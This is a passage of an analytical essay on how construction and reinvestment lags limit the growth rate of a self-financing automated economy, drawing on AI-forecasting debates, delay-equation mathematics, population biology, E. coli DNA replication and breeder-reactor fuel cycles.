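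In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems and robots could sustain and expand themselves without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee notes that self-driving taxis basically work but will still need years to spread: "It takes time to build factories, it takes time to get regulatory approval". Once a humanoid robot with all the needed abilities exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

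Going from one prototype to 100 million robots takes about 27 doublings, and going to a billion takes about 30. Fitting them into 10 to 20 years means doubling every four to nine months on average. The early doublings are easier, as Denain and Rivière point out about today's rapid growth in humanoid production. Still, Lee doesn't treat a factory's build time as a minimum doubling time in the forecast. When Cotra asks whether a clear trend of yearly doublings should be extrapolated, Lee agrees that manufacturing is very predictable once it starts to scale up, and puts more weight on whether robots will be reliable and cheap to repair.

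In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar object that robots could double every five months only if factories went up about fifty times faster than today. The growth formula partly supports them. Their five-month payback time for a robot gives a reinvestment rate of 2.4 per year, and at that rate the economy would double every five months only if the lag were about 11 weeks. Factories usually take one to two years to build, so construction would have to be five to nine times faster, not fifty. At the usual build times, the economy would double in 9 to 13 months, in each case less time than it takes to build one factory.

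That calculation leaves out their other objection, that building new factories costs far more than renting space in existing ones. Including both objections, they raise their estimate to one to two years, before adjusting for cheaper labour. They call the essay a rough research note, and elsewhere describe build time as "a small factor", since very ambitious factories can be built in less than a year.

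### The argument from parallel building

The opposite mistake also starts from plausible steps:

1. Factories under construction don't get in each other's way, so any number can go up at once.
2. Build time determines when a given factory opens and has no effect on how many others are going up.
3. So growth depends only on how many factories the economy starts.
4. So build time has no effect on growth.

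Unlimited parallel building removes the limits on space and crews, but an economy with self-financed growth must still pay for new factories out of the output of those already working. The number it can start therefore depends on how many are working, which depends on how long the earlier ones took to build. If a bakery buys every new oven out of its bread sales, an oven waiting for installation earns nothing towards the next one. The bakery may have room for a thousand ovens and still be able to order only one.

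Few people would state the argument this bluntly. The closest published statements tend to omit build time without calling it irrelevant. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer who works on AI systems, disputes the intuition that physical things must be slow to build. It argues that economics sets no theoretical limit on the productivity of new capital goods, so much better technology could make capital grow at an unprecedented rate. That is correct, but with a fixed lag, once growth is very fast, its rate rises only roughly with the logarithm of productivity.

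The post's solar power example shows how much a lag matters. Solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and the author concludes that an economy running only on solar power, and using as much electricity per unit of output as before, couldn't grow by more than 100% a year. If all the electricity goes into making new panels, the reinvestment rate is 1 per year. Growth is then 172% a year if the panels start working as soon as the energy is used, and 76% if they start a year later. The author's 100% is right for a lag of about six months.

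Binder comes close to the argument in the comments under *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, from the series on maximum growth rates. A reader worries that chip factories take too long to build, and Binder replies that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". The reader doubts that money can do this for such a complex industry. Whether or not it can, Binder's reply concerns a single industry, which the rest of the economy can pay to enlarge.

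At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, an economy grows almost fivefold during a two-year construction project, while the capital in that project produces nothing. Binder's post accounts for this delay across the whole economy by multiplying the capital each industry needs by e^(gτ), as if equipment that takes longer to build cost more. For a single industry, this gives the formula from the last section, g = a/e^(gτ).

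### A factory that earns the price of another every month

Take an economy in which each factory produces enough in a month to pay for one more, and building a factory takes a year. The reinvestment rate a is 12 per year and the lag τ is 1 year. Then g = W(12), or about 1.86 per year, and the economy doubles every 4.5 months. (Counting in whole months instead of continuously gives 4.6.)

Suppose 100 factories are working today. They earn enough this month to pay for about 100 more, but none of those will open for a year. The factories opening now were started a year ago, when only 15.5 were working, and those 15.5 could pay for about 15.5 new ones a month. So the stock is growing 15.5% a month, even though the factories' income could pay for 100% growth. Another 544 factories are under construction, and all of them will open within a year, bringing the total to 644.

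The economy doubles 2.7 times in the year it takes to build one factory, so its doubling time is well under half the build time. According to the argument from slow factories, there should be no more than 200 factories after that year. If build time didn't matter, the economy would double every three weeks (0.7 months) and have 16 million factories by then. The actual number is much closer to 200, and the doubling time is more than six times what it would be with no lag.

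In this example, the owners can build as many factories at once as they can pay for, so better ways of building in parallel would not help them. Faster construction would help a great deal. Cutting the build time to six months would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months, while making every factory twice as productive would shorten it only to 3.6 months.

A reinvestment rate of 12 per year is an extreme assumption, 6 to 12 times Binder's central range for an automated economy's maximum rate of self-reproduction. Some machines come much closer to that rate. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing work that costs $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks, a rate of almost 9 per year. But robots are a small part of what an automated economy needs, and buildings, power stations and heavy machinery take much longer to earn back their cost.

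### Once, every cycle, or in a chain

How much a one-year delay slows growth depends on whether the economy must wait through it once, must wait through it in every reinvestment cycle, or must go through a series of such delays, each of which can begin only when the previous one ends.

Binder puts the spread of AI through the economy in the first category. Firms may need several years to adopt AI that can do human work, but this at worst "delays the explosion rather than stopping it". Binder considers a few years unimportant next to the uncertainty over whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Construction time, however, lengthens every doubling because every new factory has to be built.

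A chain of experiments differs from both because each experiment needs the result of the previous one, so ten one-year experiments take ten years however many laboratories are available. The table compares these cases. The first three rows give the years that a self-financed economy needs to double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. The columns show how this changes as each unit of capital pays for ten or a hundred times as many new projects.

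| One-year delay | a = 0.8 | a = 8 | a = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Once, before growth starts | 9.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| In every reinvestment cycle | 14.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Ten experiments in a chain | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the delay occurs only once, at the start, running more projects in parallel speeds up growth as much as it would without a delay, though the initial one-year wait remains. If every cycle of reinvestment has a delay, more parallel projects still speed up growth, but with diminishing returns. A hundred times as many projects per unit of capital makes growth six or seven times as fast. Parallel building does not speed up a chain of projects in which each must finish before the next can start.

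Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists delays that recur each time AI helps to improve AI. Training a new leading model takes about three months, putting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. Forethought expects the loops with shorter delays to move first, other things being equal, but a loop with a longer delay can grow faster if its reinvestment rate is high enough. A loop with a three-month lag and a reinvestment rate of 0.8 per year doubles about once a year, while one with a one-year lag and a rate of 4 per year doubles every seven months.

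Chip factories grow through reinvestment, since more factories produce more chips, which can help pay for more factories. Successive AI models are closer to a chain if each one has to exist before it can help design the next. If each model takes three months, there can be at most four generations a year. Training many models in parallel doesn't raise that limit, though it might make each generation a larger improvement.

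Each training run is itself a long chain of steps, each of which adjusts the model that the previous step produced. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) calls the minimum time for these steps a "latency wall". Processing more text in parallel at each step only partly gets around this limit. Alexander similarly argues that making researchers think faster would help even where adding more of them wouldn't.

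Parallel work can shorten a chain of experiments in one way, by preparing for every possible result. If an experiment has two possible outcomes, a laboratory can run it alongside both possible follow-up experiments and discard the one it doesn't need. For a chain of ten one-year experiments, covering two steps at a time takes 15 experiments instead of 10 and finishes in five years instead of ten. Running all ten steps at once takes 1,023 experiments, because the number required again grows exponentially with the number of steps covered at once. The method also requires researchers to know every possible follow-up in advance, which they can't do if the next experiment depends on a machine that nobody has designed yet.

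Lee's concern about repairs is stronger when read this way. If a robot has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out, it needs a redesign, and the redesigned robot then has to run until something else fails. A company could test a thousand robots at once and find the common faults sooner. But it would still have to wait for the results before starting the next version, and testing a thousand robots for a month may not reveal a part that wears out after three years.

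## Lags that vary and spending spread over the build

So far we have assumed that every project takes exactly τ years and that the economy pays for all of it on the first day. In practice, construction times vary. According to Denain and Rivière, the fastest new factories in China take six to nine months to build, most there take 10 to 12 months, and in most Western countries a factory takes two years or more. Builders also pay for materials and machines as the work proceeds, so some of the money is spent years before it produces anything and some only a week before. A single average lag accounts for both well at moderate growth rates, but badly at extreme ones.

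### Averaging over different lags

Suppose half of all investment goes into projects that take six months and half into projects that take eighteen. The quick projects opening today were funded six months ago, and the slow ones eighteen months ago. If the growth rate is 0.5 per year, the economy was 78% of its present size at the first date and 47% at the second, which averages 63%. With a reinvestment rate of 0.8 per year, new capital therefore arrives at a rate of 0.8 × 0.63 ≈ 0.5 per year per unit of working capital, which matches the assumed growth rate.

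The general rule replaces e^(−gτ) in the characteristic equation with its average over all the lags, weighted by how much the economy spends on each:

g + δ = a·L(g), where L(g) is the average of e^(−g × lag).

L(g) falls as g rises, so the equation still has only one positive solution as long as a is greater than δ. If every project has the same lag, it reduces to the fixed-lag equation.

The mean lag in the example is one year, but growth is slightly faster than the 0.49 that a fixed one-year lag gives. A project that opens six months earlier than average dates from an economy 28% larger, while one that opens six months later dates from an economy only 22% smaller. The early projects therefore gain more than the late ones lose. Jensen's inequality is the general form of this observation. For any curve that bends upwards, as e^(−gτ) does, the average of the curve's values is at least as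 high as its value at the average, so

L(g) ≥ e^(−g × mean lag).

Of all lag patterns with a given mean, a fixed lag slows growth most. The mean lag therefore sets a minimum growth rate but barely constrains the maximum. If 99% of investment works at once and 1% takes a century, the mean lag is one year, but the growth rate is 0.79, almost as high as with no lag.

The same effect occurs in dividing cells. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares a population whose cells all divide at exactly the same age with one whose cells are equally likely to divide at any moment. If the mean age at division is the same, the first population grows at only 69% (ln 2) of the second's rate.

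They also show that the result depends on what stays constant. Variation speeds up growth if the average time stays the same, but in one of their models it slows growth if the average speed stays the same. The same can happen in construction. Suppose half of all builders work at 1.5 factories a year and half at 0.5. Their average speed is still one factory a year, but their average build time rises from 12 months to 16, and with a = 0.8 growth falls from 0.49 to 0.46. Overruns also slow growth because they raise the average build time as well as the spread.

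At moderate growth rates, the spread in lags barely affects the doubling time. An economy with a = 0.8 that builds half its factories in 11 months and half in two years, paying in advance, doubles every 1.59 years. If every factory took the average time, the economy would double every 1.62 years, about ten days longer. The effective lag, meaning the single fixed lag that would slow growth as much, is approximately the mean lag minus half of g times the variance. This correction is small unless the economy grows a lot over the range of lags.

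### Erdil and Besiroglu's model of investment delays

Erdil and Besiroglu use a spread of lags to check whether delays would undermine their case for explosive growth. Output in their model is AK, and the economy sets aside sAK of it for investment. But the investment that actually adds to capital, I, responds only gradually:

K' = I

I' = η(sAK − I).

The parameter η measures how quickly investment responds to saving. If saving jumps to a new level and stays there, investment I closes half the gap in ln 2/η years. I is an exponential moving average of past saving, with saving from τ years ago weighted in proportion to e^(−ητ). The mean lag is 1/η years.

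The same equations describe an economy in which every unfinished project is equally likely to be completed today, however long it has been under way. *Back to the Surplus* (2022), a model of growth and unemployment, assumes this directly. Firms choose a project's scale when they start it and can't change the scale until the project matures. The chance that it matures is the same in every period.

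For this exponential lag, L(g) is 1/(1 + g/η). Without depreciation, the growth equation becomes

g(1 + g/η) = a,

a quadratic whose positive solution is g = (η/2)(√(1 + 4a/η) − 1). Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same solution by writing the two equations as a matrix. They put A at 2/3 per year, which is also the value of a if the economy reinvests everything, and argue that delays have no substantial effect unless 1/η is much longer than 18 months.

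When the exponential lag averages 18 months, η equals a, and the growth rate falls to (√5 − 1)/2, or 0.618, of its lag-free value. The doubling time rises from 12.5 months to 20. A fixed lag of 18 months would reduce the growth rate further, to W(1), or 0.567, and raise the doubling time to 22 months. The exponential lag slows growth as much as a fixed lag of 14 months would.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that this effect "can be safely ignored" because A and s are much more uncertain, though they suggest choosing the other parameters a little more conservatively. That is reasonable for their main question, whether growth could become explosive, but not for estimating doubling times. They think 1/η is probably a few years, and a value of three years halves the growth rate to 0.33 per year. A fixed three-year lag would reduce it to 0.28. Compounded continuously, both rates still exceed their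 threshold of 30% growth in a year, though the fixed-lag rate only just does.

Delays matter more for economies close to the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI system that does one worker's job costs $15,000, the economy has to save about 20% of its output to grow at 0.3 per year. An exponential lag averaging 18 months raises that share to 29%. Their calculation implies that A is about 1.5 per year, the reciprocal of the 2/3 in their appendix on delays, so one of the two numbers may be a mistake. With a = 1.5, an 18-month exponential lag would leave growth at 48% of its lag-free value, compared with 62% for a = 2/3.

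### Very productive capital and the shortest lag

Exponential and fixed lags give similar results when a is 2/3, but the results differ more as capital becomes more productive. Every row of this table has a mean lag of one year.

| Pattern of lags | g if a = 0.8 | g if a = 8 | g if a = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project takes one year | 0.49 | 1.61 | 3.2 |
| Half take 6 months, half take 18 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 4.4 |
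| Two exponential stages, averaging 6 months each | 0.51 | 2.00 | 5.6 |
| One exponential lag | 0.52 | 2.37 | 8.5 |
| Half work at once, half take two years | 0.54 | 4.00 | 40 |

In the first column, the pattern changes growth by a tenth at most. In the last column, growth is 3.2 per year with a fixed lag (doubling every 79 days) and 8.5 per year with an exponential lag (doubling every 30 days). The difference comes from projects that finish almost immediately. With an exponential lag averaging one year, only 8% of projects finish within a month. But when a is 80, those projects make up more than half of the capital coming into use today, because the slower projects started when the economy was far smaller.

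For large a, the quadratic gives a growth rate of about √(aη). Making capital a hundred times as productive therefore makes growth about ten times as fast, however large a becomes. With a fixed lag, growth eventually rises only with the logarithm of a.

Models with gamma-distributed delays connect these two cases. A delay of this kind is the total time for m stages in a row, where the length of each stage is exponentially distributed with the same mean. One stage gives Erdil and Besiroglu's lag, and two stages give the third row of the table. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (Guerrini, Krawiec and Szydłowski, 2020) studies business cycles in a growing economy with this kind of investment delay. It replaces the delay with a few ordinary differential equations, one for each stage, a method known as the linear chain trick.

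With m stages and a mean lag of T, the growth equation is g(1 + gT/m)^m = a. At high productivity, growth rises with the square root of a if there is one stage, the cube root if there are two and the eleventh root if there are ten. Each added stage makes it less likely that a project will finish almost at once. In the limit of infinitely many stages, every project takes exactly T and the logarithmic relation returns.

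What produces the logarithmic ceiling, then, is a minimum lag. If no capital starts working less than τmin after the economy pays for it, no term in the average L(g) can exceed e^(−gτmin). So g is at most a·e^(−gτmin), and therefore

g ≤ W(aτmin)/τmin.

The right-hand side is the growth rate the economy would have if all its capital arrived after the shortest lag. With a = 80 and a minimum lag of six months, for example, g can't exceed 5.4, and any slower projects reduce it further.

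Even a short minimum lag substantially slows growth in the exponential model when productivity is high. Suppose every project takes one month plus an exponentially distributed wait that averages eleven months. The mean lag is still one year, but growth drops from 8.5 to 6.6 with a = 80 and from 28 to 15 with a = 800.

Some physical processes set a minimum lag. Binder, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, lists several that robots working around the clock couldn't eliminate, such as the hardening of concrete, the curing of furnace linings and the conditioning of chemical catalysts. Precast concrete takes about two weeks to cure, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production. A two-week minimum is a weak constraint. With a = 80, it would allow a growth rate of 28 per year, or a doubling every nine days. With a = 0.8, it would hardly matter. If physical processes of this length were the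 only delays left, a, rather than the lag, would limit growth in any economy with a reinvestment rate near today's estimates.

### Paying for a factory as it goes up

Now suppose that every factory takes the same time, T, but its owners pay for it in equal monthly instalments over the build. Each unfinished factory then absorbs 1/T of its price per year. An economy with K working factories spends aK a year, which is enough to keep aTK factories under construction. All of these will open within the next T years, so if nothing wears out, the number of working factories rises from K to K + aTK. Over each build time, the economy grows by a factor of

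e^(gT) = 1 + aT,

which gives g = ln(1 + aT)/T.

In the introduction's example, each factory takes two years to build and earns enough to buy two more every year, so aT is 4. The economy then doubles about every ten months if it spreads payment over the build, compared with nearly 14 months if it pays in full at the start.

Spreading the payments also weakens the limit on extreme growth. When factories take two years to build, an economy that doubles every three months needs a reinvestment rate of about 710 per year if it pays in advance, and about 130 if it pays evenly over the build. Even the lower rate requires each factory to earn the price of another every three days.

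Another derivation shows how this compares with a fixed lag. Because the economy grows by a factor of e^(gu) in u years, a payment made u years before a factory opens takes up as large a share of output as a payment e^(gu) times as big on opening day. Averaging over a build with even payments gives

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(gu) du = (e^(gT) − 1)/(gT).

The delay raises the effective cost of a factory by this factor. Dividing a by this factor gives the growth rate g, and rearranging gives e^(gT) = 1 + aT again. If the economy doubles once during the build, the factor is 1.44, compared with 2 for a factory paid for entirely on the first day.

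The effective lag is the fixed lag τ for which e^(gτ) equals the same cost factor. Expanding it for small gT gives

effective lag = T/2 + gT²/24 − …

So the effective lag is about half the build time, because the first payment comes a full build time before completion, the last comes just before completion, and the average payment comes halfway through. Binder uses this rule in *The AI Industrial Explosion* to convert six months of construction into an effective lag of about three months. The next table shows how the effective lag changes as growth speeds up.

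| aT | Doublings during one build | Doublings if the lag were T/2 | Effective lag as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 53% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 15 | 4 | 4.5 | 61% |
| 255 | 8 | 10.3 | 69% |

The rule overstates growth by less than 5% when the economy doubles at most twice per build. At eight doublings per build, the error is almost 30%, because the earliest payments come from a much smaller economy and dominate the cost.

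When spending is spread over the build, the effective lag is longer than the average wait, whereas with projects of different lengths it was shorter. Jensen's inequality applies in both cases, but to different averages. A quick project can start producing without waiting for a slow one, so the economy benefits from having both. A factory, however, needs both its foundations and its machines before it can produce, so an early instalment is tied up for its full wait even if others come late. The relevant average is therefore of the costs, e^(gu), and variation in the waits raises it.

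The distinction matters much more at high productivity. With a = 80, if 5% of projects take a year and the other 95% start producing immediately, g is 76. If instead every project requires 5% of its cost a year in advance and the other 95% on opening day, g is only 5.6. With a = 0.8, g is 0.78 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. A small early expense that every project requires is therefore enough to restore the logarithmic ceiling, even when most of the money is spent on opening day. In the formula for even payments, g also rises only with the logarithm of a, even though the last instalment has no lag.

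Economists have long assumed even payments for convenience. In their 1982 model of business cycles, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott spread the cost of each project equally over four quarters. Fabbri and colleagues credit the model with showing how construction time can amplify random changes in technology. If spending is uneven, the effective lag at moderate growth rates is the average time between payment and opening. For a factory that takes two years to build, with a quarter of the cost paid in the first year and three-quarters in the second, the lag is nine months, compared with twelve if spending were even.

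Time spent testing and adjusting a finished factory counts in full, however, because the owners have already paid for everything. A plant that takes 18 months to build and six months to bring into operation has an effective lag of about 15 months, compared with 12 months for the factory described earlier, which also takes two years in total.

### Opening a plant in stages

Some plants can begin producing before they are complete. A solar farm can generate power from its first rows of panels while workers install the rest, but a blast furnace makes no iron until it is finished.

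Suppose a two-year plant consists of two identical halves, and the builder finishes and opens one before starting the other. The whole plant still takes two years, but each half acts as a separate one-year factory, with an effective lag of about six months instead of twelve. For an economy with a = 0.8 that spreads its spending evenly over each build, opening plants in halves cuts the doubling time from 17.4 months to 14.2, and opening them in quarters cuts it to 12.4. As the stages get smaller, the doubling time approaches the 10.4 months of an economy with no lag.

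Most plants can't be divided so neatly, because the site, the power connection and much of the building have to come first. Suppose this shared work takes the first year and half the money, and the builder then adds two production lines, which open at 18 and 24 months. The doubling time is then 16 months, so staging saves about a month and a half instead of three. Staging saves less here because half of the plant's output still arrives only at the end, and the first line has to wait for a year of work that produces nothing by itself.

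## Organisms and reactors that multiply with a delay

A young animal eats for weeks or years before it reproduces, so a population, like a machine economy, grows from its own output after a delay. Demographers had an equation for this kind of growth long before Kalecki brought delays into economics, and it covers the machine economy as a special case.

### The Euler–Lotka equation

Leonhard Euler derived a special form of the equation in 1760, and Alfred Lotka derived the general one in the early twentieth century. It counts only females. Let B(t) be the number of births per year, l(x) the fraction of newborns who survive to age x, and b(x) the number of daughters per year that a female of age x bears. The females who are x years old today are the survivors of the births x years ago, so there are B(t − x)·l(x) of them. Adding up their daughters over all ages gives today's births:

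B(t) = ∫ B(t − x)·l(x)·b(x) dx.

If births grow as e^(rt), dividing both sides by B(t) leaves

1 = ∫ e^(−rx)·l(x)·b(x) dx.

This is the Euler–Lotka equation, and biologists call r the intrinsic rate of increase. Now suppose that females start breeding at age α, bear b daughters a year from then on, and never die. The integral becomes (b/r)·e^(−rα), and setting it equal to 1 gives

r = b·e^(−rα).

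This is the characteristic equation for capital with a fixed lag, so the Lambert W function solves it too. The birth rate b corresponds to the reinvestment rate, the age at maturity α to the lag, and juveniles to work in progress. If adults die at a rate δ, the left side becomes r + δ, as for capital that wears out only once it is working. If juveniles also die at rate δ, the equation becomes Mercure's version, in which capital wears out even during construction.

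### Breeding sooner or breeding more

The ecologist LaMont Cole argued in 1954 that biologists paid too much attention to how many offspring a female has and too little to when she has them. Cole's paper, which Smith and Keyfitz (2013) reprint in part in *Mathematical Demography*, compares females who all have four daughters by the age of four, but on different schedules. After an irregular start, each population settles into exponential growth at its own rate. In one example, a female has two daughters at age one and two more at age two. Births each year then equal twice the previous year's births plus twice the births of the year before that, and the population eventually multiplies by 1 + √3, or 2.73, every year. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

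| When a female has her four daughters | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All at age 1 | 4.00 | 6 months |
| Two at age 1, two at age 2 | 2.73 | 8 months |
| One a year from age 1 to age 4 | 1.93 | 13 months |
| All at age 4 | 1.41 | 24 months |

Cole called this "a compound interest phenomenon", since early daughters have daughters of their own while late ones are still unborn.

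Cole also asked how much a species gains by breeding repeatedly. Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, gives the simplified equation that Cole used, which leaves out deaths before the end of breeding. With b daughters per brood, n broods a year apart and a first brood at age α, it is

1 = e^(−r) + b·e^(−rα) − b·e^(−r(α+n)).

If females mature in one year and have ten daughters per brood, a population that breeds once multiplies by 10 each year, and one that breeds forever multiplies by 11, the same increase as adding one daughter to the single brood. If females take five years to mature, the annual factors are 1.59 and 1.85, and a species that breeds once would need about 22 daughters to keep up with one that has ten every year. Later broods matter more in the slower population because it has grown less by the time they arrive. For the same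 reason, an economy that doubles every few months would grow little faster if its machines lasted 30 years instead of ten.

The best-known comparison of faster development with higher fertility comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1965 studied species that colonise empty habitats. He plotted a female's output of daughters against her age as a triangle, rising from zero at maturity to a peak and falling back to zero, and then shifted the triangle along the age axis. As Caswell (2026) reports in *Delayed reproduction has unexpected effects on population growth and structure*, Lewontin concluded that speeding up development by about 10% was roughly equivalent to raising fertility by about 100%, and supported this with examples from insects.

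The simple equation, written as b = r·e^(rα), shows when such a trade is possible. It implies that maturing one doubling time sooner is worth as much as doubling fertility. For a 10% cut in α to be worth that much, the population has to double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold, while one female matures. That is conceivable for an insect that lays hundreds of eggs in an empty habitat, but not for species that multiply more slowly.

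Human populations are at the other extreme. Caswell cites a 1925 calculation by Louis Dublin and Lotka that postponing all births by five years would have lowered the intrinsic growth rate of the US population from 0.0055 to 0.0036 per year. At the higher rate the population doubles every 126 years, so a five-year delay is 4% of a doubling time and by itself should slow growth less than a 3% cut in fertility would. The calculated drop is larger, about what a 5% cut would cause, probably because some women die during the five additional years. The machine economy with a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, where building 10% faster was worth only about 5% in price, is much closer to the human case than to Lewontin's insects.

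A human population whose women have fewer daughters can grow faster than another if they have them earlier. In Singapore in 1956–58, a newborn Chinese girl could expect to have 2.88 daughters and a newborn Malaysian girl 2.64, yet the Chinese population was growing by 35.1 per thousand a year and the Malaysian by 38.1. *The Significance of Age Pattern Fertility in High Fertility Populations* examines how the ages at which women have children contribute to such differences.

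Organisms can sometimes develop faster without a detectable drawback such as fewer eggs, whereas builders charge more for a faster job. In *Genetic Constraints to Life-History Evolution in the Pitcher-Plant Mosquito, Wyeomyia smithii*, Bradshaw and Holzapfel bred some lines of mosquitoes for fast development and others for slow. The fast lines had a higher capacity for population growth, and the selective breeding changed neither survival nor fecundity.

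When a population is shrinking, delay slows the decline. The factor e^(−rα) is then greater than 1, because earlier generations were larger. Caswell calculates that at Japan's 1947 birth and death rates, postponing births by an average of three years would have slowed population growth. At the 2019 rates, which imply a decline of 1.3% a year, the same delay would slow the decline. Likewise, an economy that replaces only half the capital it wears out, with a = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, shrinks at 5% a year with no lag and at 3.9% with a five-year lag.

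### A bacterium that doubles faster than it copies its DNA

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a single circular chromosome, which a cell must copy before dividing so that each daughter gets one. In one common laboratory strain, copying takes about 40 minutes and the cell divides about 20 minutes later, according to the values used in *Phenotypic delay in the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance*. The whole process takes about an hour, but in a rich broth the number of cells can double every 20 minutes.

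Charles Helmstetter and Steve Cooper solved this puzzle in 1968. They used a technique nicknamed the "baby machine" to collect cells that were all at nearly the same stage of life, and followed DNA copying in 13 different growth media. They concluded that a fast-growing cell starts a new round of copying before the last one has finished.

Copying always begins at the same point on the circular chromosome, the origin. Two sets of copying machinery leave it in opposite directions and meet on the far side 40 minutes later. The origin itself is duplicated at once, so each of the two new origins can start another round when the first is only halfway done. At a 20-minute doubling time, the round that allows a cell to divide began an hour before that division, when the cell's grandmother was born. If rounds couldn't overlap, a cell that kept dividing every 20 minutes would run out of finished chromosomes,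 and, as *Novel Principles and Methods in Bacterial Cell Cycle Physiology* points out, some daughters would have no DNA.

The number of origins follows from the timing. Every time an origin duplicates, one additional cell appears an hour later. The number of origins today is therefore the number of cells there will be in an hour. A population that doubles every 20 minutes doubles three times in that hour, so it has on average

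2^(60/20) = 8

origins per cell. In an economy with a fixed lag, all committed capital, finished or not, is e^(gτ) times working capital, and this is the same formula. One of the eight origins corresponds to the present cell and the other seven to cells that do not exist yet.

| Doubling time | Average origins per cell |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 |
| 40 minutes | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 8 |

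(Origins duplicate almost simultaneously, so a single cell has 2, 4 or 8 of them. The 2.8 is an average over cells with two and cells with four.)

*E. coli* is therefore a working counterexample to the argument that nothing can double faster than the slowest process it has to complete. It is also good evidence about what does set the pace. *Is cell size a spandrel?* describes Helmstetter and Cooper's finding that the hour from the start of copying to division stays about the same for doubling times from 20 to 60 minutes. Better food can cut the doubling time to a third without making copying any faster, so copying can't be what limits growth over this range. (In poorer media, copying slows down as well.)

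The cell can grow only as fast as it can make everything else, above all ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. A ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids and can link about 20 a second, so it could build the protein for another ribosome in a little over six minutes. This is an AK model with A at about 0.16 per minute. For the cell to double every 20 minutes, its ribosomes need to spend about a fifth of their time on new ribosomes, which leaves the rest for the enzymes, membranes and other parts the cell needs.

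Copying keeps up because cells start new rounds in proportion to their growth. In the 1960s William Donachie predicted that a round begins whenever the cell reaches a fixed volume per origin. According to *Robust replication initiation from coupled homeostatic mechanisms*, single-cell measurements show that this volume varies by only about 10% at any given growth rate, though how the cell controls it so precisely is still poorly understood. *Simultaneous regulation of cell size and chromosome replication in bacteria* describes one long-standing proposal, in which proteins that trigger copying build up until there are enough for each origin.

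The hour-long lag does little to slow the bacterium's growth because it applies only to DNA, which makes up about 3% of a cell's dry mass. With overlapping rounds, the cell builds each copy evenly over 40 minutes and then waits another 20. By the formula for spreading payments over a build, this multiplies the DNA that each cell has to carry by 4.3, but the amount is still small. If all new cell material had to wait an hour before it could do any work, the same reinvestment rate would double the population only every 48 minutes, which is less than the lag but well over twice the actual doubling time.

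### Breeder reactors and the wait for fuel

A breeder reactor runs on plutonium and turns ordinary uranium into more plutonium than it burns, so a fleet of breeders can in principle supply the fuel for its own expansion. But the new plutonium is inside used fuel and cannot start another reactor right away. Operators first have to remove the used fuel and let it cool, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium and makes it into fresh fuel.

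As a rough example, a large power reactor might have 3 tonnes of plutonium in its core, produce a surplus of 0.25 tonnes a year, and have a third of its core replaced every year. Without any delay, the surplus would be one-twelfth of the stock per year, and the fleet's fuel would double every 8.3 years.

If only the surplus had to wait two years, the doubling time would rise to 9.6 years. But the plutonium that goes back into the same reactor has to wait as well. Each year a reactor gives up 1.25 tonnes and needs 1 tonne back, so if K is the plutonium in reactors and τ the time that fuel spends outside them,

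K'(t) = (1.25/3)·K(t − τ) − (1/3)·K(t).

This is the equation for capital with a lag and depreciation, where a is 0.417 per year and δ is 0.333.

| Time outside the reactor | Doubling time | Plutonium outside, per 3 tonnes in reactors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years | 0 |
| 1 year | 11.7 years | 1.2 tonnes |
| 2 years | 14.9 years | 2.4 tonnes |
| 3 years | 18.1 years | 3.5 tonnes |

Each year of delay adds more than three years to the doubling time. When nothing wears out, a one-year delay can add at most 0.69 years. The effect is about five times as large here because five tonnes of plutonium go through the delay for every tonne of surplus. Cutting the turnaround from two years to one shortens the doubling time to 11.7 years, while raising the surplus by a quarter shortens it only to 12.2.

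The same applies to any economy that spends most of its investment on replacing worn-out capital. It has little left for growth, and the replacements also take time to build.

### Where industry differs

Breeder fuel is a closer model for industry than a bacterium is, because a half-built factory, like plutonium in a cooling pond, produces nothing. But only the fuel reproduces itself, and the rest of the economy must supply the reactors and reprocessing plants.

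*E. coli* also doubles fastest in a broth full of sugars, amino acids and other ingredients that it would otherwise have to make itself. On poorer food it takes an hour or more. Other organisms made most of those ingredients, often over months, and a doubling time that included growing them would be far longer than 20 minutes. In the same way, a robot factory that buys finished motors, chips and electricity can expand much faster than an economy that has to make them all. Fruit flies, which some people cite as evidence that robots could double quickly, call for the same caution because a fly larva also starts with a supply of food.

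A bacterium also makes nearly all its own working parts within a few thousandths of a millimetre of where it needs them, and a protein can drift across the cell in less than a second. When the cell divides, both halves have everything they need to grow and divide again. No factory is self-contained in this way. Building a second car plant takes steel, machine tools and transformers from other firms, and if the whole economy is doubling, those firms have to build new plants too.

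Organisms also don't keep up their maximum rate for long. If a single *E. coli* cell and its descendants doubled every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in about two days. According to Blomquist, Cole regarded any growing population as in a temporary state on its way to a stable size. In nature, food usually runs out after a limited number of doublings. Biology therefore offers good evidence about how delays affect growth while supplies last, but much less about how long an industrial economy could keep its suppliers growing at the same pace.

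## Many industries with different lags

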